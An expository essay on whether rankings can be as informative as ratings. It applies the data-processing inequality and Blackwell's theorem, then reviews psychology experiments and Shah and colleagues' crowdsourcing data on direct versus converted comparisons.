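# Ratings, Rankings and the Data-Processing Inequality: When a Ranking Is as Informative as a Score

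## Why ratings seem to carry more information than rankings

A rating is a number that a judge gives to one item, such as 7 out of 10. A ranking puts items in order without recording the distances between them. Researchers also call these cardinal and ordinal signals. Anyone who collects judgements has to choose between them, whether the judges are students grading one another's homework or online workers labelling data for a machine-learning system. According to a familiar and mostly correct argument, ratings must be at least as informative as rankings, because sorting the ratings produces a ranking but the ratings can't be recovered from it. This argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

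*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the choice between scoring and comparing with a small task in which paid online workers judge how relevant images are to a search for the word "Internet". In one version, the worker sees one image and scores its relevance from 0 to 100. In the other, the worker sees two images and picks the more relevant one. A pick has two possible values and can carry at most one bit of information, while a score has about a hundred and can carry up to about 6.7 bits.

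With two items, a ranking is just a comparison, which can be direct or converted. In a direct comparison, a worker judges the pair and says which item is better. In a converted comparison, a worker rates each item separately, and somebody later works out the order from the ratings. For example, if image A got 70 and image B got 55, A wins. The two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse because they look identical in a spreadsheet.

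### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Room for 6.7 bits is only an upper limit. A worker who types random numbers uses the whole scale, and nobody can learn anything about the images from the result. The quantity that matters is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from seeing another. Write W for the quality of the items and X for the signal. The entropy H(W) measures the uncertainty about W in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and H(W|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing X. Then

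I(W;X) = H(W) − H(W|X).

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and W are independent. It measures the average reduction in uncertainty over all possible answers, so a single surprising answer can still leave an observer less certain than before.

Suppose W is the more relevant of two images, and each image is equally likely to be W before a worker answers. A worker who always picks correctly supplies one bit per answer. A worker who picks wrongly one time in ten, whichever image is better, supplies 0.53 bits, and one who picks wrongly one time in five supplies 0.28. Because even occasional errors greatly reduce the information in an answer, the number of possible answers is a poor guide to how much anyone learns from them.

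Now let somebody process the signal. They take X and produce from it a second signal, Y, by rounding, sorting, averaging or adding random noise, without going back to the items. W, X and Y then form a chain, W → X → Y, in which Y depends on W only through X. The data-processing inequality states that for any such chain

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

The proof takes a few lines. By the chain rule for mutual information, two signals together carry what the first one carries plus whatever the second one adds once the first is known. Either signal can go first:

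I(W;X,Y) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X)

I(W;X,Y) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

The term I(W;Y|X) is zero because Y adds no information about W once X is known. Setting the two lines equal therefore gives I(W;X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y). The last term cannot be negative, so I(W;X) ≥ I(W;Y).

That last term is also the exact amount of information lost, which is how much more an observer who has Y would learn about W by seeing X. When it is zero, the two sides are equal and Y is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything the data contain about W. Yao Xie makes this link in lecture notes on information theory, using a chain that runs from an unknown parameter to the data to a statistic computed from the data. The standard example is a coin of unknown bias. After a hundred independent tosses, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias, so discarding the order of heads and tails loses no information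 about it. So processing does not always destroy useful information, and whether sorting a set of ratings does so depends on what W is.

### The same result for decisions

Bits are an odd measure of how useful a signal is for deciding which image goes at the top of the page. One signal could carry more bits than another and still be less useful, if the extra bits concern differences among images that nobody would put there.

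In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell compared signals by what people can do with them. He treated a signal as an "experiment", which specifies, for each possible state of the world, a probability distribution over what the observer will see. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an observer can achieve with the first any expected losses achievable with the second. This standard is demanding because it covers every set of available actions and every way of attaching losses to them.

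Y is a garbling of X if someone could produce Y from X alone, possibly with added randomness, by a procedure that does not depend on the state of the world. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes this with matrices. Let P hold the probabilities of each outcome of X in each state, and let M hold the probabilities that the garbling turns each outcome of X into each outcome of Y. The garbled experiment is then PM. Let D be any decision rule for Y, which specifies what to do after each outcome. Because (PM)D = P(MD), applying MD to X gives the same expected loss in every state as applying D to Y.

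A person who holds X can run the garbling themselves and act on the resulting Y as someone who holds only Y would. The best rule for X is therefore at least as good as the best rule for Y.

This is the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem. The hard direction is the converse, that if X is at least as good as Y for every decision, then Y must be a garbling of X. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for problems with two possible states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the case of finitely many outcomes, then gives a new proof and removes that restriction. It follows from the converse that if Y is not a garbling of X, a person would do better with Y for at least one decision. For many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other, so each is better for some decisions.

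An invented numerical example illustrates both versions of the result. A worker has rated images A and B separately, and before the ratings, the two images were equally likely to be the better one. Suppose the gap between the two ratings behaves as follows.

| Gap between the ratings | Chance if A is better | Chance if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead | 40% | 10% |
| A slightly ahead | 30% | 20% |
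| B slightly ahead | 20% | 30% |
| B far ahead | 10% | 40% |

The converted comparison merges the first two rows into "A wins" and the last two into "B wins". It is right 70% of the time and carries 0.12 bits about which image is better. The gap carries 0.15 bits because a wide gap justifies 80% confidence and a narrow one only 60%, while someone who has only the order can be 70% confident every time.

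Now suppose a wrong choice costs a dollar and an expert who is always right charges 25 cents. Someone who knows only the order would lose 30 cents on average by choosing, so they should pay the expert every time. Someone who also knows the gap should choose when it is wide, at an expected cost of 20 cents, and pay the expert when it is narrow. Wide and narrow gaps are equally common, so the average cost falls to 22.5 cents. The gap is therefore useful even to someone who only wants to know which image is better.

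### The argument for ratings, step by step

These tools make the case for ratings look close to a proof. Shah and colleagues set out the argument in 2014 to test it. In a longer paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that if the argument held, no estimate from ordinal data could ever outperform one from cardinal data. The strongest form of the argument is as follows.

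1. Each item has some quality. Call the qualities of all the items together W. People collect judgements in order to learn W, or to make a decision whose outcome depends on it.
2. A judge who rates the items produces a set of numbers, X, on a scale with enough steps to tell the items apart.
3. Anyone who holds X can sort it into a ranking without looking at the items again.
4. The ranking that the same judge would have given if asked for one directly has the same statistical relation to W as some garbling of X, for instance the sorted ratings with a few random slips added.
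5. Nothing that a person can make from X alone carries more information about W than X does, or supports better decisions.
6. Therefore asking for ratings is never worse than asking for a ranking of the same items.

Whether the second premise holds depends mostly on how the form is designed. Electowiki's *Cardinal voting systems* points out that a rating ballot can hold more information than a ranked one only if its scale has more steps than there are candidates. A worker who rates ten images on a three-step scale has to give some of them the same rating, and can't record any preference between those. A scale from 0 to 100 has enough steps to separate all ten, though the worker may still give two of them the same number.

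Premise 3 is trivial, and premise 5 is the data-processing inequality together with the easy half of Blackwell's theorem.

Premise 4 requires only that, for every possible W, direct rankings have the same probabilities as the garbled ratings, because information about W and expected losses depend only on these probabilities. The judge need not form numbers mentally and then compare them, and a direct ranking need not match the sorted ratings on any particular occasion. The premise is attractive partly because a worker presumably needs some sense of how relevant each image is to say that one is more relevant than another. If so, a worker who rates the images reports that sense, while a worker who compares them reports only which one seemed more relevant.

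Even if every premise holds, the conclusion has limits. It compares a full set of ratings with a ranking of the same items, which for two images means two ratings versus one comparison. It also does not account for the time and money needed to collect the answers.

The argument still holds against the objection that analysts handle numbers badly and would be safer with a ranking. An analyst with that concern can sort the ratings, discard the numbers and use the resulting order. If premise 4 is true, that analyst loses nothing by collecting ratings first.

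Part of the argument is sound whether or not premise 4 is true. The other premises establish that converting ratings into a ranking can never add information about quality, and a simple example shows what is often lost. Suppose a judge rates three items 9, 8 and 2 out of 10. Ratings of 9, 3 and 2 would give the same ranking, and so would 3, 2 and 1. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, 165 different sets of three ratings produce this ranking. Somebody who has only the ranking cannot tell that the second item was nearly as good as the first and the third was far behind, or whether the judge thought even the best of them was any good.

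Figure skating used to convert ratings into rankings routinely. *Rankings Versus Ratings* (2015) describes the old 6.0 system, in which judges gave each skater two marks from 0.0 to 6.0, in steps of 0.1, one for technical merit and one for artistic presentation, for a total of up to 12.0. The rules then used only the order of each judge's totals and ignored the gaps between them. A judge who gave three skaters 11.8, 11.7 and 9.0 had the same effect on the result as one who gave them 11.8, 9.1 and 9.0.

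In both examples, somebody started with numbers and made the ranking by discarding the distances between them. Only premise 4 extends the conclusion to rankings that people give directly. That premise is a claim about how people judge, so no theorem can establish it.

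## Checking whether the data-processing inequality applies

Checking premise 4 requires distinguishing three signals. Suppose somebody wants to know W, the qualities of two answers to the same question.

- R is the pair of ratings, such as 7 and 6 out of 10.
- f(R) is the converted comparison, in this case a win for the first answer.
- C is the direct comparison.

The function f is a fixed rule applied to numbers already collected, so the chain W → R → f(R) holds by construction, and I(W;f(R)) ≤ I(W;R) however careful or careless the judge is. To give C, however, the judge goes back to the answers. The data-processing inequality guarantees I(W;C) ≤ I(W;R) only if C could be produced from R alone, possibly with random errors added. Otherwise, the inequality doesn't apply, and either signal may carry more information about W.

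A direct comparison C adds an average of I(W;C|R) bits of information about quality W for someone who already has the ratings R. If this quantity is zero, W → R → C is a Markov chain and the ratings are at least as informative as the comparison. If it is positive, W → R → C is not a Markov chain, but the ratings may still be more informative.

Shah and colleagues identified this gap in 2014, but their wording was loose. They wrote that the inequality "does not apply when comparing cardinal and ordinal work from humans", which is right if it means that people's answers don't meet the theorem's condition. Elsewhere in the paper they reason about what would follow if "the data-processing inequality were true", but the inequality is true of every chain W → X → Y, so no experiment could refute it. People can compare better than they rate without contradicting it, because their comparisons do not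 come from their ratings.

Shah and colleagues are more careful in the longer paper, which became a journal article in 2016. They write that the inequality would show ratings to be at least as informative as comparisons if "this conversion were valid", and that the conversion assumes the same type of statistical fluctuation in both. They rejected that assumption because, in most of their tasks, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons converted from ratings.

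### Two reports of one impression

Let V be the judge's inner impression of how good the items are. It is not the rating, which is only what remains after the judge has turned V into a number. A more realistic picture has two branches:

W → V → R → f(R)

W → V → C

Information about W can be lost at each arrow. By the data-processing inequality, neither I(W;R) nor I(W;C) can exceed I(W;V). The inequality does not bound either of them by the other, because no arrow runs between R and C. In Blackwell's terms, R and C are both garblings of V, but neither need be a garbling of the other.

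For example, a judge reads two answers and finds both decent, with A slightly clearer than B. The judge rates both 7 on a ten-point scale but, when asked which is better, picks A without hesitating. The comparison records a small difference that the ratings miss, but it doesn't record that both answers were decent.

Even this picture favors the argument for ratings, because it assumes that the judge forms the same V in both formats. If people notice different things when they compare than when they rate, they form two different impressions, and the inequality no longer gives R and C the same upper limit on information.

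### An example in which neither format is better

Suppose a company has pairs of answers, A and B, to customers' questions. For each pair, it must decide which answer to send and whether the answers are acceptable at all. A and B are equally likely to be the better answer. Half the time both are acceptable, and half the time neither is. A judge's impression is right 90% of the time about which answer is better and 85% of the time about acceptability, and the two kinds of error are independent.

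When the judge rates the answers, half the pairs tie. In the other half, the higher-rated answer is the better one 90% of the time. Someone who picks the higher-rated answer and tosses a coin for ties is therefore right 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70% of the time. Whether the ratings are high or low shows whether the answers are acceptable, just as accurately as the judge's impression does. A direct comparison loses this information about acceptability but keeps everything in the impression about which answer is better.

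| Signal | Right about which is better | Right about acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Impression, V | 90% (0.53 bits) | 85% (0.39 bits) |
| Ratings, R | 70% (0.27 bits) | 85% (0.39 bits) |
| Converted comparison, f(R), with ties kept | 70% (0.27 bits) | 50% (0 bits) |
| Direct comparison, C | 90% (0.53 bits) | 50% (0 bits) |

Neither the ratings R nor the comparisons C is a garbling of the other. Someone choosing which answer to send can pick the better one 90% of the time with C but at most 70% of the time with R, so C can't be made from R. R can't be made from C either, because someone deciding whether the answers are acceptable can be right 85% of the time with R but at most 50% of the time with C.

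A company that has already checked its answers for acceptability should ask for comparisons, even though the ratings carry more information about the two facts together (0.66 bits, versus 0.53 for the comparison).

A finer scale reduces ties, and it helps if the judge uses the extra steps to record differences they actually noticed. If the judge fills them in at random, and the random gaps look like the real ones, a reader can no longer tell which pairs would have been tied. The ratings are then still right 70% of the time but carry only 0.12 bits about which answer is better.

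### Evidence that the format changes the judgement

Psychologists have long known that people can tell two things apart far more reliably than they can label either one alone. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) studied this with tones in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*. In their experiment, 120 undergraduates heard one tone at a time and had to name its place in a set, such as number 4 of 10, which is a kind of rating with a right answer. The sets had 6, 8 or 10 tones, each 6% or 12% higher in frequency than the one below it. The correct number appeared on screen after every response.

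After some practice, the responses carried between 1.26 and 1.52 bits about which tone had sounded. Perfect identification would convey 3.32 bits for ten tones and 1.58 bits for three. Adding tones to the set did not increase the information conveyed. Stewart and colleagues list similarly low limits from earlier experiments on other attributes, including 1.7 bits for saltiness and 2.2 bits for loudness.

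Yet the listeners nearly always knew whether a tone was higher or lower than the one before, with only 1.2% of responses putting it on the wrong side. This figure comes from the numbered responses, and the listeners had just seen the correct number for the previous tone, help that raters seldom get. However, the contrast between labelling stimuli and telling them apart does not depend on that help. According to Stewart and colleagues, people's estimates of magnitude typically vary about a hundred times as much as their judgements when telling the same stimuli apart.

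Their explanation turns the usual picture around. In their relative judgment model, a listener hears the difference between the current tone and the last one, converts it into steps on the response scale, and adds it to the last correct answer:

response = previous correct number + judged difference in steps + noise

Most of the error enters when the listener converts the difference into a numbered response, and the error increases when more responses remain possible. On this account, the listener makes the comparison first and derives the number from it.

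To test the model, the experimenters gave 19 people false feedback on 5% of trials, moving the "correct" number by one step. The next response shifted by an average of 0.57 of a step in the direction of the error. Listeners who matched each tone to a stable memory of the whole scale should have ignored the false number. The model predicts a shift of a full step, and the experimenters suggest that the shift was smaller because listeners also remembered something of the tone before last.

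Other psychologists dispute the model. Brown, Marley and Lacouture found that accuracy rises after a large jump between tones. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model predicts this rise but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, a later paper with two experiments, reports evidence against relative judgement in this task, and Chandrasekaran (2019) describes opinion as ranging between two strongly divergent positions. The choice between ratings and comparisons does not have to wait until this dispute is settled, because several rival models also place the noise in the step from a fairly accurate impression to a numbered response. On either view, the arrow from V to R loses information that a direct comparison of two tones would preserve.

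In gambling experiments, ratings and rankings disagree in a consistent direction, whereas extra noise in the ratings would make them disagree at random. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired safe bets with long shots of about the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose a bet from each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

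Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) point out that if the same psychological process lies behind prices and choices, the two should put the bets in the same order. The students' prices and choices often disagreed. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they priced the long shot higher. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, occurred in only 3% of all cases.

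Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could explain the reversals. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and that choices and prices each randomly misreport this preference at some rate. The proportions of the four possible combinations of choice and price then determine p(1 − p). This product cannot exceed 0.25, but the data from their three experiments give values from about 0.27 to 0.32, so random errors around a single preference cannot explain the results.

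The third experiment used real payoffs, a roulette wheel and 14 carefully instructed students. A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available shows how stable the reversal could be. One student chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points three times, but then priced the near-certain bet at 400 each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same kind of reversal among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

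But a reversal alone does not refute premise 4. If people always chose the bet they had priced lower, an analyst could work out every choice from the prices, so the choices would still be a garbling of the prices. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and asked for buying prices, gives better evidence. The difference between the two possible losses had a correlation of 0.82 with how many people chose the safe bet, but did not affect which bet got the higher price. The ratio of the two prizes had a correlation of 0.55 with how many people priced the long shot higher, but almost no correlation with choices. So the choices and the order of the prices each reflected something the other did not, as was the case with the company's two answers.

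According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, people who set a price start from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards too little. People who choose between bets have no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. This explanation also limits what the experiments imply for ratings, because the subjects gave selling prices rather than marks out of ten. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the odds, so the dollar scale seems to have caused the reversal, rather than the mere use of numbers.

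A direct comparison also puts both items in view, while a rater may see only one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated the effect of the view by keeping the response scale fixed. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, and the others saw only one. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays, gives the average prices:

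| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap in the first row could be chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the rows is far too large to be chance (p < 0.001). Hsee explains the change by how easily people can evaluate each feature on its own. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Students who see both dictionaries can judge the number of entries by comparing them.

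He then used this idea to predict a reversal. In a second study, 112 students set salaries for programmers. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the required language, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate reported a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than the number of programs. As predicted, they offered more to the candidate with high grades, while students who saw both tended to favor the experienced one.

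People gave numbers throughout both studies, so the effect came from whether they saw the options together or one at a time, not from a switch between rating and comparing. Hsee also describes an earlier experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White that changed both at once, as a real choice between R and C usually does. Participants considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together and said which was more acceptable, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, most gave the equal split the higher rating. Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman (1999) review many studies with such changes.

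Nobody can say which answer about the neighbour is correct, but a later experiment by Hsee (1998) is less ambiguous. People who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so its owner could throw the broken ones away and still be better off. People who saw both sets side by side preferred the larger one. Those who judged the sets separately missed an advantage that matters under almost any standard, and sorting their judgements afterwards would not recover it.

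### Two replies in defence of ratings

A careful rater could compare the items first and then choose numbers that agree with the comparison. If the better item always gets the higher number, C equals f(R), so the Markov chain holds again, and the ratings also record the distance between the items. But the rater has to see the items together and break every tie. With ten items, the numbers have to agree with 45 separate comparisons. If the items arrive one at a time or go to different raters, there is no prior comparison for the numbers to match.

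People do not reliably compare items before scoring them without instructions. Shah and colleagues gave each worker a whole set of items in one sitting and converted only the answers to consecutive questions into comparisons. Those answers should have been the easiest to keep in order, but the converted comparisons were still less accurate than direct ones in most tasks. Anyone designing a new form can ask raters to compare before they score, but someone using old ratings cannot assume that the raters did so.

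Another reply is to collect both formats. The chain rule seems to settle the matter:

I(W;R,C) = I(W;R) + I(W;C|R)

The last term cannot be negative, so ratings and comparisons together carry at least as much information as ratings alone. By the same reasoning, they carry at least as much as comparisons alone. With both, the company would recover the whole impression and reach 90% accuracy on one decision and 85% on the other.

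But the rule doesn't account for cost. If every answer costs the same, and the company only wants to know which of the two to send, it could buy comparisons from three workers for the price of two ratings and one comparison. When the workers' errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time.

The rule also assumes that asking one question leaves the answer to the other unchanged. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students from the roulette experiment and pointed out their inconsistencies. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so once they saw how an opponent could use the inconsistency to take their points, and two refused to change anything. A judge who has just rated two answers 7 and 6 may likewise pick the first to stay consistent. The comparison then repeats f(R) and adds no information.

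### Conditions that make the chain plausible

Anyone applying the inequality to a direct comparison should check how closely the two questions draw on the same judgement. The conditions below also matter for language models, which can answer differently in the two formats. If any condition fails, C can contain information that R lacks. Meeting them all still does not prove that C is a garbling of R, because noise can enter when a judge turns an impression into a number.

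- **Same judge.** Two people may know different things about the items, so one person's ratings need not contain what another person's comparison would.
- **Same view of the items.** If the comparison shows both items side by side, the rating form should too. Otherwise, raters may give little weight to features that are hard to evaluate alone, such as the number of entries in a dictionary.
- **Same moment.** A judge's memory and standards can change between the two questions, and the item just before can pull a rating towards itself, as it did with the tones.
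- **Same effort.** A judge who hurries through fifty ratings but thinks carefully about ten comparisons has put information into the comparisons that the ratings never had.
- **A scale fine enough to avoid ties.** The judge must also use the extra steps to record differences they noticed. A 73 and a 71 from someone who would have been equally happy to write them the other way round are a tie in disguise.

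## Measuring the error in each format

Finding out how far direct and converted comparisons differ in practice requires collecting both and checking them against the truth. Shah and colleagues did this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly gave each worker either a rating version or a comparison version. Both versions covered the same questions, all of which had numerical answers.

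A rating in these experiments is any number given to one item, including a guess at a person's age or the distance between San Francisco and Austin. In the comparison version, workers saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. Shah and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions. They counted a tie as half an error, the average error from choosing by coin toss.

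| Task | Items | Direct comparisons | Converted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 8 | 40% | 42% |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 10 | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of image search results | 20 | 31% | 35% |

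The first five rows give the share of wrong answers. Taglines and search results have no known right answers, so the last two rows give the share of answers on which workers disagreed. Disagreement runs higher than error. For example, two workers who each independently pick the wrong item 20% of the time disagree 32% of the time. Workers can also agree because they share a mistake.

Some of these figures differ in the 2014 preprint, where Shah and colleagues reported an error of 46% for converted distances, which would mean that the raters did barely better than chance. The 2016 journal article has 20%. The direct errors in the first five rows are the same in both versions, but four of the five converted errors are lower in the journal. For taglines, the preprint had a lower error for direct comparisons (29%) than for converted ones (31%), and the journal article reverses that order. The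 journal's figures are the ones to use, and they make a weaker case for comparisons.

### How much of the gap could be chance

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in all five tasks with right answers. If the two formats were equally accurate, all five gaps would favor the same format about one time in sixteen. Most of the individual gaps are small, though, and whether they reflect more than chance depends on how many answers they are based on.

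*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) lists the number of answers for every task except the circles. For distances, the 408 direct comparisons and 392 converted ones give the gap a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be luck. The gap for ages is 4 points with a standard error of 3.2, and the gap for spelling is 2 points with a standard error of 4.8. Only the 9-point gap for piano notes is more than twice its standard error, which is 3.7.

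These calculations treat every answer as independent, but each worker gave several, and a careless worker makes several errors, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The result for the circles is still convincing, because fifty workers with a dozen pairs each would supply about 600 comparisons per format, and the 11-point gap would then be roughly seven times its standard error.

In the experiments, direct comparisons had a clear advantage for circles and a probable one for piano notes, but made very little difference for distances and spelling.

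### Ties

A converted comparison can fail because the worker put the items in the wrong order or because the worker gave both the same number. Shah and colleagues do not report these separately, but the standard deviations in their table make it possible to work them out. Suppose a share t of the pairs are ties, which score half an error, and a share e are in the wrong order. The average error is then m = e + t/2, the average of the squared errors is e + t/4, and

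t = 4[m(1 − m) − s²],

where s is the standard deviation. For circles, m is 0.17 and s is 0.31, so about 18% of the pairs were ties and 8% were in the wrong order. Rounding in the published figures makes the share of ties uncertain by two or three points.

| Task | Ties | Wrong order | Wrong order, as a share of untied pairs | Direct error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 18% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
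| Ages | about 0% | 17% | 17% | 13% |
| Distances | 6% | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| Spelling | 13% | 36% | 41% | 40% |
| Piano notes | 8% | 25% | 27% | 20% |

Ties account for about half of the converted error for circles. Workers had to say how much of a box each circle filled, and many presumably rounded to the nearest five or ten percent. For distances and spelling, the formats have almost the same error when ties are excluded. Excluding ties slightly favors the ratings, however, because tied pairs are probably close ones, and the workers who compared directly had to answer the close pairs too.

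The treatment of ties also changes how many bits a comparison carries. These figures assume that either item of a pair is equally likely to have the larger answer and that errors are equally common in both directions. A direct comparison of two circles is wrong 6% of the time and carries 0.67 bits about which is larger. A converted comparison with ties broken by coin toss is wrong 17% of the time and carries 0.34 bits, so it takes about two of them to match a direct one. If the analyst leaves the ties in, a converted comparison carries about 0.44 bits, because the ties show which comparisons to distrust. For distances, a direct comparison carries 0.34 bits, a converted one with coin tosses 0.28, and a converted one with the ties left in about 0.30.

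### Whether comparing is faster

Workers finished the comparison version of every task faster than the rating version. In the circle task, the median time was 98 seconds for comparisons and 181 seconds for ratings. In the age task, it was 31 seconds for comparisons and 70 seconds for ratings. Shah and colleagues conclude that ratings typically take much longer.

Ratings take longer per task, but a worker in the comparison version had half as many questions to answer. For ages, Rastogi and colleagues report 225 direct comparisons and 275 converted from ratings, which add up to 500, or five from each of 100 workers. Each rater therefore judged ten photographs, and each comparer answered five questions about pairs of photographs. That works out at 6 seconds per comparison and 7 per rating. For piano notes, both formats took about 13 seconds per answer. Comparisons were slower for distances (10.5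 seconds against 9), spelling (79 against 66) and taglines (50 against 34).

Workers took about as long to rate an item as to compare two. Because each comparison covered two items, a worker could get through the whole set once in roughly half the time. That saving disappears if each item has to appear in several comparisons. For example, rating ten items takes ten answers, while comparing every pair of them takes 45.

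The difference in workload may also have affected accuracy. Workers earned 20 cents per task in both formats, but raters had to give twice as many answers, so some of them may have hurried. Random assignment does not remove this problem because the longer task was part of the rating format. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of asking for a number from the effect of asking for twice as many answers.

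### Using the ratings without converting them

If the gap for circles is real, it is evidence against the premise that a direct comparison is a garbling of the ratings. The best guess from one worker's two ratings is usually that the higher-rated item is larger. That guess, f(R), was wrong almost three times as often as the direct comparison, C.

The error table compares C with f(R), not with R itself, so it does not establish that people should collect comparisons. R may still be more useful than C because it keeps the gaps between scores, which the conversion discards.

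Shah and colleagues also tested this by estimating the true values from each kind of data. They randomly drew five workers who had rated the items and five who had compared them. They modeled each rating as the true value plus random noise, so estimating an item's value amounts to averaging its ratings. For the comparisons they used the Thurstone model, in which the result of a comparison is the sign of the quality difference after Gaussian noise is added. They repeated the procedure 100 times.

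Only three of the seven tasks allowed this. Taglines and search results have no true values to estimate. Each worker saw different circles, so there was nothing to average, and the photographs fell into groups with no comparison linking one group to another.

The table gives the mean squared error per item (lower is better) and Kendall's rank correlation with the true order (higher is better). Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of items in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

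| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave the better order in all three tasks and the smaller squared error in two. They did so with half as many answers, since five people comparing distances gave 40 answers and five people rating them gave 80. Ratings did better only on squared error for spelling, and their lead of 0.008 is too small to be meaningful. In the preprint, the standard deviation across runs for spelling is 0.122 for comparisons and 0.207 for ratings. In the journal version, these fall to 0.035 and 0.045, but both are still more than four times the lead. The 100 runs are also not independent, because they draw repeatedly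 on the same hundred or so workers.

The result for distances looks the most impressive, but it is also the most suspect. A rank correlation of 0.085 means that the averaged ratings put only 54% of pairs in the right order. According to the journal's error table, single raters got 80% of consecutive pairs right, and averaging five raters should help. The correlation fits the preprint's error of 46% much better. All the averages for this test are identical in the preprint and the journal, although the error for distances fell from 46% to 20% between them. Shah and colleagues may have corrected the raw errors without rerunning the estimates. If the distances are set aside, comparisons tied with ratings on squared error for spelling, did modestly better for piano notes, and gave a better order in both.

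The way the data were rescaled is another reason not to treat the squared errors as a general verdict. In the preprint, Shah and colleagues explain that they rescaled every set of estimates, and the true values, to run from −1 to 1, to imitate an analyst who already knows the range of the answers. Comparisons need this rescaling because no number of them can show whether two cities are 500 or 1,500 miles apart. It also hides any tendency of raters to guess too low or too high overall. An analyst who wants the distances in miles has to ask for at least some of them in miles.

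### Testing whether the two kinds of comparison differ

Rastogi and colleagues used the same data to ask whether direct and converted comparisons could have come from the same distribution, rather than which format had fewer errors. The hypothesis they tested is that, for every pair of items, such as two photographs, the probability that a worker picks the first is the same in both formats. The test doesn't require known correct answers, so it applies equally to taglines and search results.

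The test measures how much the two sets of results differ, pair by pair, with a single number. It then shuffles the labels "direct" and "converted" among the answers many times and recalculates the number after each shuffle. If the formats make no difference, the real labels should produce a number similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

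They pooled six tasks (all but the circles), which gave 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted ones, covering 74 items. The p-value was 0.003, so they concluded that the distributions differ. The results for single tasks are more uneven.

| Task | Direct comparisons | Converted comparisons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 225 | 275 | 0.001 |
| Taglines | 305 | 195 | 0.083 |
| Search results | 630 | 370 | 0.187 |
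| Piano notes | 265 | 235 | 0.514 |
| Spelling | 184 | 204 | 0.657 |
| Distances | 408 | 392 | 0.75 |

Only ages have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and they may account for much of the combined result. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the formats differ more in subjective tasks, among which they count ages, taglines and search results. The p-values fit that explanation, but they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, and the data were spread very unevenly. The photographs formed separate groups, which suggests that all workers compared the same few pairs. With five fixed pairs, each would have about 45 direct answers. Ten piano notes form 45 pairs, so 265 answers would leave about six for each. With so few answers per pair, a pair-by-pair test can easily miss a difference, even though the error rates for piano notes, pooled over all pairs, differ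 by 9 points.

The shuffling moves single answers between the formats as if each came from a different person, although each worker supplied four to ten. Keeping each worker's answers together when shuffling would be safer and might raise the p-values.

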